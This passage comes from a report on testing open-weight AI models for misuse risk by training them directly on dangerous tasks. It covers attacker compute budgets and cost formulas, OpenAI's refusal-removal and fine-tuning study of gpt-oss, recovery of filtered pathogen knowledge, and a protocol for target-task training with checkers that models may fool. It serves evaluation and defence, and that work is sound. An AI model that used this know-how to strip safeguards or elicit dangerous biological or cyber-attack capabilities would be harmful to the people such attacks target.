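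Computational biology is easier to train on because a program can score each attempt in minutes. In the gene-activity task, Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained on data from one organ. To discourage shortcuts, they rewarded one measure of quality and rejected any program that did badly on a second. They then tested the resulting program on two other datasets, where it scored 0.71 and 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the best existing method on both. These scores were still only a proxy for biological insight, and an adversary would be similarly unsure whether a computer's high score for a design reflected its real quality.

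Persuasion covers quite different tasks. Someone messaging a large audience can measure clicks within hours and constantly find new people to try. But clicks are a poor measure of changed beliefs, and a person who has seen through one approach can't be used as a fresh test of another. Model judges might substitute for a human audience. Xiaomi used judges to compare the visual quality of competing web page designs, and its models improved at web page design during training. Judging the look of a web page is at least somewhat like judging persuasiveness, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the lack of an exact checker rules out training. They would need tests on real people to find out whether a model trained with such judges had become more persuasive.

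AI research includes some of the best tasks for this method, such as the speed contest. But testing whether a new training method works on a large model requires training one. Xiaomi spent $0.9 million on the reinforcement-learning run for the smaller of its two models and $2.6 million on the run for the larger. An adversary could run small experiments instead, but would then depend on the results holding at a larger scale. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI research. They thought it unlikely to help much, since the model had already been trained extensively on software and research problems. Their reasoning is about training across the field, and it applies less to training on a single research problem whose solutions can be scored well.

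### Two results from gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tested it on five simulated networks, four of which they rated as easy. It scored zero without hints, even after training on 264 separate security challenges. The following year, gpt-oss-120b used test-time training to beat the best known results on the Erdős problem and a related inequality. The two situations were very different, so the later results don't show that test-time training would have raised the score on the simulated networks.

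In the mathematics problems, the search began with random constructions that met the rules, so the model only had to improve on valid solutions. On the Erdős problem, it beat the earlier record even without training. A record there required only a slight improvement on the best earlier result. On the networks, by contrast, the model had no complete success to improve on. The method also needs a graded score, so someone would have had to add milestones to the networks first.

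The attempts also differed in length. Each attempt in mathematics ended with a single program that had ten minutes to run. A network attack takes a long series of actions, and one bad decision can ruin it. gpt-oss failed mostly because it used its time and tools poorly, and it is unclear whether practice on the same network would have corrected this. Finally, a better mathematical bound is useful as soon as someone has checked it, while a successful attack on a simulation still has to work on a real network.

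The zero result also does not prove that training on the networks would have failed, because Wallace and colleagues trained only on separate challenges. A direct test would train gpt-oss on one of the five networks, with credit for milestones, and compare it with an unchanged copy given the same number of attempts.

A limited search of preprints found no published case in which a model scored zero on a dangerous-capability task and then completed it after training on that task. The search did not cover news reports, the wider web or the biomedical literature, so an example may exist. In the closest result, Sun and colleagues' model started from zero on a set of harmless factory puzzles and mastered them. The lack of a dangerous example is only weak evidence that the method fails, because few people have both the means to try it and a reason to publish the result.

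General progress has also made some earlier scores of zero less informative. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of security tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, including Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview, substantially exceeded that trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

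Open-weight models have also improved. Given only the entry address and the goal, GLM-5.2 completed 10.8% of the attacks on the *RangeFactory* networks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 8.1%. gpt-oss failed on a different set of networks, and there may be many *RangeFactory* networks on which the newer models would never succeed. But on those where they sometimes succeed, even a pass-or-fail reward would provide enough signal to begin training.

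## Setting the compute budget for the adversary

After choosing which tasks deserve a trial training run, an evaluator has to decide how much to spend on each. The amount should depend on which attackers they are worried about, since a government's budget can be a thousand or more times larger than a hobbyist's.

### Choosing the attacker

The glossary of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes a hostile non-state group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The Code is a voluntary set of rules that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its profile of the group is about the theft of a developer's weights, not the misuse of weights that are already public, but it is still a reasonable picture of a serious private group. The third row of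 the table borrows from this profile, and the other rows are judgements.

| Attacker | Money for one target | Hardware | Skill and time | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $10,000 | Hosted training, or a few rented chips | One programmer with public code, for weeks | One |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | Rented chips | A few specialists, for months | Many, easiest first |
| Well-funded organisation | $1 million | Dozens of rented chips | About ten professionals, for several months | One or two |
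| State | $10 million or more | Its own data centres | Large teams and laboratories, for years | Several at once |

An adversary's scarcest resource limits how much compute it can use. A million dollars is little use to a group that can't find chips to rent or has to act within a week.

For criminals who want money, the expected proceeds also cap the budget. If success is worth V, and S(b) is the chance of success after spending b, the attack is profitable on average only if S(b) × V is greater than b. With a 10% chance of getting $1 million, an attacker who spends more than $100,000 loses money on average. Some groups can expect far more. Wei and colleagues note that ransomware alone moves more than a billion dollars a year from victims to attackers. A state or terrorist group may not care about profit, in which case this cap doesn't apply.

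Evaluators also need to consider how many attackers there might be. If 100 individuals each spend $10,000 and each has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one will almost certainly succeed. A budget that looks too small to worry about for a single attacker may still be worth testing if thousands of people could afford it.

### What one target costs

The total cost to an attacker is roughly

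C = F + T × R × n × (L × q + v),

where

- F is the fixed cost of expertise and of building somewhere to practise;
- T is the number of targets;
- R is the number of training runs per target, including failed ones;
- n is the number of attempts in each run;
- L is the number of tokens in each attempt;
- q is the price per token, including the cost of training on it;
- v is the cost of checking one attempt and resetting the task.

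Wei and colleagues similarly distinguish compute used before an attack, to build skills that carry over to many tasks, from compute used on the task itself. The first kind belongs in F because the attacker spends it only once, however many targets there are.

The speed contest and the Erdős problem give a starting point. Yuksekgonul and colleagues assume an average of 3,000 tokens per prompt and 16,000 per answer. At 19,000 tokens per attempt, 25,600 attempts use about 490 million tokens. The run cost around $500, so q was about $1.03 per million tokens.

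That price leaves out several terms of the formula, including the cost of checking programs, the researchers' salaries and the cost of developing the method. Each program for the mathematics problems could run for up to ten minutes, so checking 25,600 of them could take nearly 4,300 hours of running time. An attacker can now skip much of the development work because the researchers have published their code.

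Many dangerous tasks would need much longer attempts. An agent that explores a computer network has to read the result of every command and could easily use 500,000 tokens per attempt. At the same price per token, 25,600 such attempts would cost about $13,000.

Failed runs can multiply the compute an attacker needs. If each run has a one-in-four chance of working, the attacker needs four runs on average, but about eight for a 90% chance of at least one success. In the key-and-hammer puzzles, roughly one in four runs learned to switch on every obstacle. An evaluator therefore learns little from a single failed run on such a task.

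### Prices in late 2026

The same training run now costs more than it did when the method appeared. Thinking Machines charges separately for reading prompts, writing answers and training. The table shows what the run described above costs at two sets of prices for gpt-oss-120b, those that Sundial copied in January 2026 and the current ones in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

| Part of the run | Tokens | January price per million | Current price per million |
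|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | 77 million | $0.18 | $0.33 |
| Writing answers | 410 million | $0.44 | $0.84 |
| Training | 486 million | $0.52 | $0.737 |
| Whole run | | about $450 | about $730 |

Most of the increase came on July 17, 2026. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines blamed the rising cost of computing.

The choice of model and the length of each attempt matter far more than this increase. Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion weights, is the largest model on the price list.

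| Model and length of attempt | Cost of 25,600 attempts | Attempts for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 19,000 tokens | $730 | 35 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, 500,000 tokens | $40,000 | 650,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 19,000 tokens | $26,000 | 970,000 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro, 500,000 tokens | $690,000 | 37,000 |

The cost in the second row is higher than the earlier $13,000 partly because the service charges three times as much to train gpt-oss-120b on long texts. Even so, gpt-oss-120b accepts only about 131,000 tokens at a time, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro about 262,000, so the attacker would have to split each attempt into pieces. An agent also rereads its earlier work before every new command. If gpt-oss-120b used 100 commands per attempt, this rereading would add about $10,000 to the second row, even at the discounted price for text the service has recently processed.

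As a made-up example of how the terms combine, suppose a group spends $300,000 on specialists and a realistic copy of the target network. It then makes five runs with gpt-oss-120b, each with 25,600 attempts of 500,000 tokens, and pays $1 per attempt to reset and check the copy. Tokens cost about $198,000 and resetting and checking cost $128,000, for a total of around $625,000. A second target running the same systems would add only about $325,000 if the group could reuse its copy.

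Attackers who rent their own chips face different prices. The index described in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* tracks the hourly cost of renting an H100. It averaged $6.62 in the second half of 2023 and had fallen to $2.79 by July 2025, but was still $2.80 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an October price of $2.74 for actual transactions, compared with a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, $1 million pays for about 365,000 hours, enough to run 500 chips for a month.

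### Hosted training and private hardware

Hosted training is convenient because the provider supplies the hardware and deals with breakdowns. The provider can also watch for suspicious work, but it has to act before a customer exports the trained add-on, which can then be run elsewhere, as Huynh explains.

A provider can cut off every user of a closed model at once, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

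A company that rents out chips usually knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but it may not see what the model writes. An attacker who owns the chips avoids even that scrutiny. A careful attacker with a dangerous target therefore has good reason to avoid hosted training. Evaluators should use hosted prices to estimate cost, but they shouldn't assume that a provider will be watching.

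Private training can also be cheaper than hosted training. Huynh estimates that fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 50 million tokens cost $20 on the hosted service before the July increase and would cost about $4.55 on a rented A100, an older Nvidia chip. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips and so has an interest in this comparison. The estimate also assumes that the renter keeps the chip busy, and Huynh says hosted training is usually cheaper below around 40–50% use. Still, for a small model, an evaluator who uses hosted prices to calculate how many attempts an attacker can afford could get a number several times too low.

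Getting the hardware is harder for the largest models. At one byte per weight, Kimi-K3.1-Pro is 2.8 terabytes, so just holding the weights would require 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, and training needs more memory. Renting 64 H100s for a month would cost about $126,000 at the October transaction price, well within the budget of the well-funded organisation in the table. But *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that in spring 2026 even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to find, and half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had sold out. A shortage like this could delay a private group for months, though it would matter less to a state with its own data centres.

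### One target against forty tasks

An attacker can spend $1 million on a single target. An evaluator doesn't know which target that will be, so matching the attacker on each of 40 dangerous tasks would cost $40 million, about 15 times what Xiaomi spent on the reinforcement-learning run for its larger model.

The actual cost should be somewhat lower, because the evaluator can stop work on a task as soon as the model succeeds and can use one practice environment for several tasks. A developer may also own its chips and pay less than the market price. Even so, few evaluators could afford full-size runs on every task, and each way of cutting costs can make the model look safer than it is.

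The simplest way to save money is to test only a sample of the tasks. Suppose the evaluator chooses eight of the 40 tasks at random, spends $1 million on each, and sees no success. By the 5% convention used earlier for runs of failures, as many as 11 of the 40 tasks could still be within the attacker's reach. Testing 20 tasks without a success would reduce that number to four. Both calculations assume that a full-size run always succeeds on a task that is within reach, which is optimistic. The evaluator could instead choose the tasks that look easiest to train on. Failures would then be more reassuring if the evaluator chose well, but these calculations would no longer apply.

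The evaluator can also start small and increase the budget only for tasks where the model shows promise. For example, they could spend $1,000 on each of the 40 tasks, $10,000 on each of the best 12, $100,000 on each of the best four and $1 million on the best one, for a total of $1.56 million. However, a task that would respond to a large budget can look hopeless at a small one. In the simplest model of pass-or-fail training, a success rate that starts at 1 in 1,000 reaches only 1 in 500 halfway to take-off and 1 in 100 nine-tenths of the way there. An evaluator who dropped the task at the halfway point would probably see nothing unusual in the results.

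For the same reason, fitting a curve to the cheap runs and extending it to $1 million can give a badly wrong estimate. AISI measured steady gains as budgets grew, but it did so with unchanged models. A training run that stays flat for a long time and then improves sharply doesn't follow such a trend. Extrapolation is safer when the model already succeeds sometimes and the evaluator has results at several widely spaced budgets.

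Another approach is to keep spending until the gains stop, which requires a sensible definition of stopping. Wei and colleagues point out that average success on a benchmark often follows a curve of the form

pass@k = exp(−c × k^(−b)),

where c and b are positive constants. With c = 3 and b = 0.3, ten attempts solve 22% of the tasks and 100 attempts solve 47%. The next attempt after that adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so the evaluator might decide that the curve has flattened. But 1,000 attempts would solve 69% and 10,000 would solve 83%. It is better to measure the gain from each doubling of the budget than from each extra attempt.

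Performance that stays flat across several doublings of compute may still improve later. The model in the factory puzzles got past its plateau only after a change of reward. An evaluator who reaches a plateau should therefore try another method before stopping, or at least report the result as a plateau for the method used.

Small tests are still useful despite these problems. A success at $1,000 shows that every attacker in the table with the necessary skill can do the task, and evaluators don't need to spend more to establish that. Failures, however, become harder to interpret as the attacker's assumed budget grows.

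### Allowing for the years after release

An attacker who downloads the weights today can wait for cheaper chips or better methods. TTT-Discover appeared five months after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Yuksekgonul and colleagues list EvoTune, MiGrATe and ThetaEvolve as concurrent projects that share its general idea of training a model on a single problem. An evaluator in August 2025 could reasonably have expected somebody to try this, even without knowing how well it would work.

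To allow for later improvements, an evaluator can convert a future attacker's budget into the amount of testing it would buy today:

test budget = B × m / h.

Here B is what the attacker will spend, h is the later price of computing as a fraction of today's, and m is the factor by which the later method reduces the computing needed. Suppose B is $100,000 and the evaluator wants the test to cover two years. If chip rents fall by 30% a year, h is 0.49, and the test should cost about $204,000. If a new method also needs only a third as much computing, m is 3, and the figure rises to about $612,000.

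The 30% matches the average yearly fall in the SemiAnalysis index from late 2023 to March 2026, but all of that fall came before the second half of 2025. Between December 2025 and April 2026, the index's range for longer contracts rose from $1.45–2.00 an hour to $2.10–2.70. Assuming a steady fall would have been wrong for 2026, when the hosted price of the TTT-Discover run rose by about 60%.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of paid tokens, weighted by use, fell by 39% between October and November while chip rents rose. The article attributes the price drop to sharper competition. But this average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, so it may overstate how much the price of the same work fell. One month is also too short to establish a yearly rate.

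There is less evidence about how fast methods improve. On the packing task, Jiang and colleagues' trained guide nearly matched TTT-Discover for less than half the cost, and both methods appeared in 2026. So m reached about two within a year on that task, but the result may not hold for others. An evaluator could sensibly calculate the test budget for several values of m, perhaps from one to ten, and report all the results. If the decision changes within that range, the evaluator should say so.

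The formula also fails when a new method reaches a result that the old one would never have reached with any affordable amount of compute. In the speed contest, 25,600 attempts from scratch with the unchanged model fell far short of the human record, and nobody knows how many more it would have needed. Testers could not have safely relied on any multiple of the 2025 testing budget instead of trying the new method. The only remedy is to test again when such a method appears. Retesting can at least warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model.

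Evaluators can limit how far ahead they look, because attackers will move on to better open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) cites independent measures that place it within one generation of the leading American models. An attacker choosing a model for a hard task in August 2026 would have had little reason to prefer gpt-oss-120b, except that it is far cheaper to train. Two or three years is probably a reasonable period to cover, though a model small enough to run on cheap hardware may stay useful for longer.

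### What official texts ask evaluators to assume

Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires developers who sign the Code to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk scenario. It gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation but sets no monetary figure for misuse. If the scenario involves a state, the test should therefore reflect what a state could do. If developers take this requirement seriously, it also covers target-task training, which the Code does not name. Appendix 3.3 separately requires developers to test whether their safeguards survive attacks such as fine-tuning, to the extent that they rely on those safeguards.

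Appendix 3.4 adds that evaluation teams need enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. It suggests that an evaluation period of at least 20 business days, or about a month, is appropriate for most risks and methods. But the non-state group profiled in the Code has several months, and someone with published weights has no time limit. The Code also says that developers should take research trends into account when they identify risks, which supports some form of projection but doesn't specify one.

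American guidance is less specific. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a second draft of its guidelines on misuse in January 2025. The draft attributes misuse risk partly to attackers' motivations, resources and constraints, and partly to society's defenses. This is a good reason to describe the attacker before choosing a test, but an evaluator can't use it to decide whether to spend $1,000 or $1 million.

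Among developers, Tse and colleagues asked what a well-resourced actor could extract from open weights, and Wallace and colleagues went further, assuming spending in the millions. Some developers' tests use much less compute. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Its examples of adjusted compute include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in some tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the chance of success within five attempts. With gpt-oss-120b, even the individual in the table could afford about a thousand times as many attempts.

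Wei and colleagues explain that SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a model fine-tuned within a set computing threshold as a derivative of the original, under the same rules. Such a threshold keeps the original developer responsible for small changes to its model and holds others responsible for large changes they make. Target-task training uses very little computing compared with building a large model, so it would normally count as a small change. But an evaluator can't use such a threshold as an attacker's budget, because it divides responsibility between companies and doesn't estimate how much computing an attacker could use.

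A developer that wants others to be able to judge its tests should state the sum it assumes the adversary will spend, the date of the prices, the number of people and months, and the number of targets. The phrase "a well-resourced actor" is too vague, because it could describe almost any row of the table from the second down.

### Do skill and data matter more than computing?

A sceptic might say that all these budgets measure compute when most real attackers are limited by expertise. Most don't know how to train a large model, build a faithful copy of a target or recognise a good biological result, and more chips won't give them that expertise. Many also could not get suitable training data.

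This is surely right for some attackers. Even in the Code's profile, computing may not be the main expense. If ten professionals cost €15,000 each per month, four months of their time comes to €600,000, which leaves €400,000. A group that can't openly advertise the work may find it harder to recruit experts than to rent chips. If nobody in the group can build a reliable verifier, spending more on computing may not raise its success rate.

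Target-task training weakens the argument about data, because the attacker needs a verifier instead of examples. For laboratory biology, though, a verifier may be as hard to obtain as good data.

Running the training also requires less and less skill. Yuksekgonul and colleagues needed expertise to invent their method, but anyone can now start from their code and use a hosted service for the hardware. Once one capable group publishes a working tool, F no longer includes the work of developing it for other attackers. The tool doesn't give them knowledge of the target, or the judgement to notice when a training run is exploiting a faulty checker.

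A budget should therefore list skill separately instead of converting it all into money. An evaluator could first have an expert team do a training run and record what specialist work it required and how many hours that work took. They could then ask a competent programmer with no specialist knowledge to repeat the run using only public code. If the expert team succeeds and the programmer fails, the task may be out of reach for most individuals, but well-funded organisations and states remain a concern. The skill objection is weakest for these attackers, who also have the most money for computing.

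## Running the training test and reading its results

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Their study is the main precedent for testing a model by training it. But they trained the model on one set of tasks and scored it on others, whereas an adversary can train on the target task itself.

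### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this overlooked what a determined adversary would do. They assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Such an adversary couldn't build gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. To imitate this adversary, the researchers applied OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

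For biology, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, trained it to search the web while reasoning, and trained it on several sets of biology questions. Building some of these sets took more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so a novice working alone would probably produce a weaker model.

They scored the resulting model on four biology tests. One covered practical knowledge that biologists seldom write down, another required long answers about biological threats, and two involved identifying what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. For one of the procedure tests, PhD biologists wrote up 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, so the model had to work out the faults without looking them up.

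The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. It generally scored higher than three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, though often by very little. Its clearest lead over them was on the unpublished protocols, where the original gpt-oss also scored higher than they did. On four other tests, from the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

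The researchers did not train the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss. As they point out, the comparison therefore underestimates what someone could make those models do. This means it probably overstates both gpt-oss's lead and the risk its release would add.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school, college and uncategorised sets. They used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model worked in a terminal with security tools and could browse the web. Because many people publish solutions to old challenges, the researchers had o3 list the websites that carried solutions and blocked those sites. They also blocked any page that contained a challenge's hidden string and almost any page that contained the challenge's name,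 and they saw no cheating.

Training raised gpt-oss's score on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the model did no better than o3 on any of the cybersecurity tests. On the five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. The researchers also tried training gpt-oss to imitate successful attempts by a predecessor of o3, and having it choose the best of several possible next commands. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

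According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where gpt-oss never refused and browsing found helpful information only 4% of the time. So the study is mainly evidence about what a developer can uncover in a finished model. It contains few signs that the extra training created dangerous skills, but it was not a very hard test of whether training could.

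The researchers acknowledge several limits that could make the worst case look milder than it is. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps, with plenty of cryptography exercises but no newly discovered flaws in real software. The programs around the model were basic. Reinforcement learning may also do little for a model that lacks knowledge, and OpenAI had filtered some dangerous biology out of the pre-training data. An adversary could try to put it back with more pre-training. Some scores were also uncertain by several percentage points.

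### What other developers and institutes have done

Thinking Machines' fine-tuning study of Inkling, its open-weight model of July 2026, seems to have resembled OpenAI's removal of refusals more than OpenAI's training in biology or security. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the variants tested for dangerous capabilities as "refusal-suppressed". The company concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The model card gives no scores for these variants, so readers can't judge how far they were from any danger level. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) describes the same test and conclusion for a smaller model released two weeks later.

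Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly concluded that an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in current AI systems.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, lets others repeat such tests. It measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when someone removes its safeguards. In two families of open models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, this difference grew with model size. Developers of open-weight biology models such as Evo 2 often remove data on dangerous pathogens before training. Scale AI and several partners tested this safeguard, rather than refusals, by fine-tuning such models and examining their internal layers. They found that harmful knowledge may survive the filtering and that common techniques can recover it.

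No developer or government institute appears to have published a test in which it trained a model on a dangerous task and then scored it on that same task. The review by Paskov and colleagues suggests that even weaker forms of adversarial testing are uncommon. Some unpublished tests may exist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers share unpublished details with government institutes, and that testers sometimes have very little time before a release.

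### Why a test on new tasks is not enough

The professional challenges in the gpt-oss study measured whether training on easier challenges improved performance on harder ones. That is the right test if the concern is a general hacking model that anyone could download and use against a new target. But a model might learn one target without improving at anything else, so the small gain on the professional challenges is not an upper bound on the gain from training directly on one of them.

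Field training can still help target-task training. If it raises the success rate on the target from almost zero to 1 in 1,000, even training with a pass-or-fail reward will have some successes to reinforce. An evaluator who already has a field-trained model should start from it, since a well-funded adversary would.

Newer open models also make the missing experiment more practical. In July 2026 the news site Forkast reported a test of Kimi K3 on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This was a different network from those on which gpt-oss scored zero, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. But if the rate is near 10%, more than half of all groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, and training could begin immediately. The experiment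 would be expensive because the attempts are long. At the $46 per full run that AISI paid on its own simulated network, 500 attempts would cost $23,000 before any training.

### A protocol for training on the target

An evaluator could run the missing test in five steps:

1. Choose tasks on which the model has scored zero, and fix the list before training begins.
2. Supply a checker for each task, but no solutions.
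3. Train a fresh copy of the model on each task separately, and repeat the run several times.
4. Give an unchanged copy the same total number of attempts.
5. For both copies, plot the share of runs that have succeeded against the money spent.

Both copies should start without refusals. Otherwise the trained copy might succeed only because it had learned to comply, and the evaluator would mistake this for a gain in skill.

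Before training, the evaluator should read the transcripts to make sure a broken task or a short time limit did not cause the score of zero. Two kinds of task are also worth adding to check the test itself. One is a harmless task of similar length that the same training method has solved before. If the method now fails on it, something is probably wrong with the training software. The other is an impossible version of a dangerous task, such as exploiting a program whose security flaw has been fixed. If the checker accepts an attempt at it, the model has either fooled the checker or found an unknown flaw, and the evaluator needs to find out which.

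The evaluator designing the checker usually knows the solution, but a real adversary may not. Rewarding each step of the known solution would therefore lead the model along a route that the adversary would have to discover. Milestones that apply to many exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws) are more realistic, because an adversary could plausibly set them without having solved the target. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, used a security test called ExploitBench that records how far a model gets along a chain of milestones in developing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, more than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at such work. An evaluator with enough budget could run the training once with general milestones and once with solution-based ones, and treat the solution-based result as a pessimistic estimate.

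Each task needs a fresh copy of the model. If the evaluator trained one copy on task after task, later results would reflect practice on earlier tasks as well as training on the target task. Each task also needs several runs, because results vary a lot by chance.

#### Matching the unchanged copy

The unchanged copy should get every advantage that doesn't require training, including good prompts, the same tools and the chance to build on earlier attempts, which made a big difference in the speed contest.

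A trained model and an unchanged one can make the same number of attempts at different costs. At the hosted prices from late 2026, a run like the one in the speed contest would cost $730, about half of it for training. For the same money, the unchanged model could make about 50,000 attempts instead of 25,600. Trained models may also write longer answers. In the mathematics experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the original's 3,248. They similarly warn that their own method used more computing per attempt than the models they compared it with, because it ran two models at every step.

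For this reason the protocol needs both the matched attempts and the plot against spending. Matching attempts isolates the effect of changing the weights. The plot shows whether an adversary with a given budget would do better to train the model or to keep querying it without training.

#### Reading the plot

A run counts as a success once any attempt passes the checker and a person or a second checker confirms the result, even if the model later loses the ability.

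Suppose that three of five trained runs and one of five unchanged runs succeed within $730. The trained curve then ends at 60% and the unchanged curve at 20%. Even if training had no effect, a split at least this favourable to training would happen about a quarter of the time. A split of four to none would happen only about 2% of the time.

A safety evaluator can act without that level of certainty, because three confirmed successes show that the task can be done for $730 or less, plus the cost of checking. The comparison with the unchanged copy matters for explaining the result and for deciding whether to spend the next evaluation's budget on training or on more attempts.

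For tasks with short attempts, five trained runs and five unchanged runs on each of nine tasks would cost about $49,500 at the prices above. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in training credits for safety research on open-weight models, so a single grant could cover the test, at least on harmless tasks.

Outside evaluators could run such a test before the weights are public if the developer opens hosted training first. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Customers could train the model on the company's servers from November 5 but could not download their trained versions. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once external safety testing was complete. One week leaves little time to repeat runs and read transcripts, so a longer gap would be more useful.

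Any copy that succeeds is itself a hazard. Wallace and colleagues kept the weights of their trained models private and described their training only in general terms. Evaluators who train on specific dangerous targets have even more reason to do both.

### Can't a model pass any test if it trains on it?

A critic might say that a success under this protocol means nothing because the model was trained on the test, just as students who see the exam questions and answers in advance can get full marks without understanding the subject.

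The criticism is right when the training material contains the answers, but the protocol supplies only a checker. If a lock has a six-digit code, for example, a model trained on the code will soon repeat it, which proves nothing. A model that can only try codes and see whether the lock opens has to find the right one among a million. It has a 2.6% chance of doing so in 25,600 attempts with no repeats, and training on the failures hardly helps, because each failure rules out only one code. If the lock also shows how many digits are correct, anyone can open it within 60 tries by changing one digit at a time.

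In all three cases the model "trains on the test". Whether it passes depends on how much the checker reveals and how well the model can use that information. An adversary would face the same conditions, so the evaluator should want to measure how well the model does under them.

Training with a checker also fails quite often, which couldn't happen if the criticism were right. For example, training with only a pass-or-fail reward did not improve the models' performance on the factory puzzles or the large route maps.

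The critic is right that breaking into one simulated network after thousands of attempts at it doesn't show that a model is good at hacking in general. The model's score doesn't belong in the same column as ordinary benchmark results. It shows only that someone with the same model, checker and budget can complete this task. Whether they could then break into a real network depends on how closely the simulation resembles it.

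Once an attempt succeeds, training rewards it, and the model may memorise the hidden string and repeat it without redoing the work that led to it. A rising success rate late in a run could therefore be due to recall. Evaluators can prevent this by generating a new hidden string for every attempt. If the adversary would have only one try at the real target, evaluators should also test the trained model on altered copies of the task, for instance with different addresses, passwords and layouts.

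### How much familiarity alone explains

A model can also improve because it becomes more familiar with the kind of question, the tools or the required answer format. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) tried to separate this effect from differences in reasoning ability. They built on an earlier proposal, train-before-test, which gives every model some relevant training before comparing scores.

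The method has two stages. The first trains the model by reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, mainly to teach it the format. The second trains it on the benchmark questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question several times, and any attempt that matches the most common answer earns the reward.

They applied this to a mathematics model with seven billion weights and to several versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions were ahead by 27 percentage points on average. After all the models received the same practice, the gap almost disappeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, was an exception and kept its lead.

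To check whether the models were just learning the particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same, so most of the improvement carried over to similar questions, as one would expect from familiarity. The effect also appears outside mathematics. On a test of diagnosing patients from hospital records, a model that scored poorly at first matched human doctors after practice.

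A very small change can produce part of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues made their original model begin every answer with the word "Alright", its score on competition problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from full reinforcement learning.

Evaluators, unlike adversaries, have reason to care whether an improvement comes from familiarity with the tools and format or from learning about the target task, because this affects how far the result applies. The protocol could therefore include a third copy of the model, trained on harmless tasks with the same tools and format but never on the target. If this copy does as well as the one trained on the target, the original test probably understated the model's ability on many similar tasks, and the evaluator should repeat the whole benchmark with a model that has had some practice. If only the target-trained copy succeeds,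 the result depends on what it learned about that task.

Majority voting cannot replace the checker in a target-task test. If the model has always failed a task, its most common answer is wrong, and rewarding that answer would only make the model repeat the mistake more consistently. Wang and Heckel warn that this kind of training can fail when a model lacks basic competence.

### Faults that can spoil the test

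Some faults make a model look more capable than it is, and others hide what an adversary could achieve. The table lists five common ones.

| Fault | Typical sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked solution | The model goes straight to the answer without exploring | Remove the leak and start again from the original weights |
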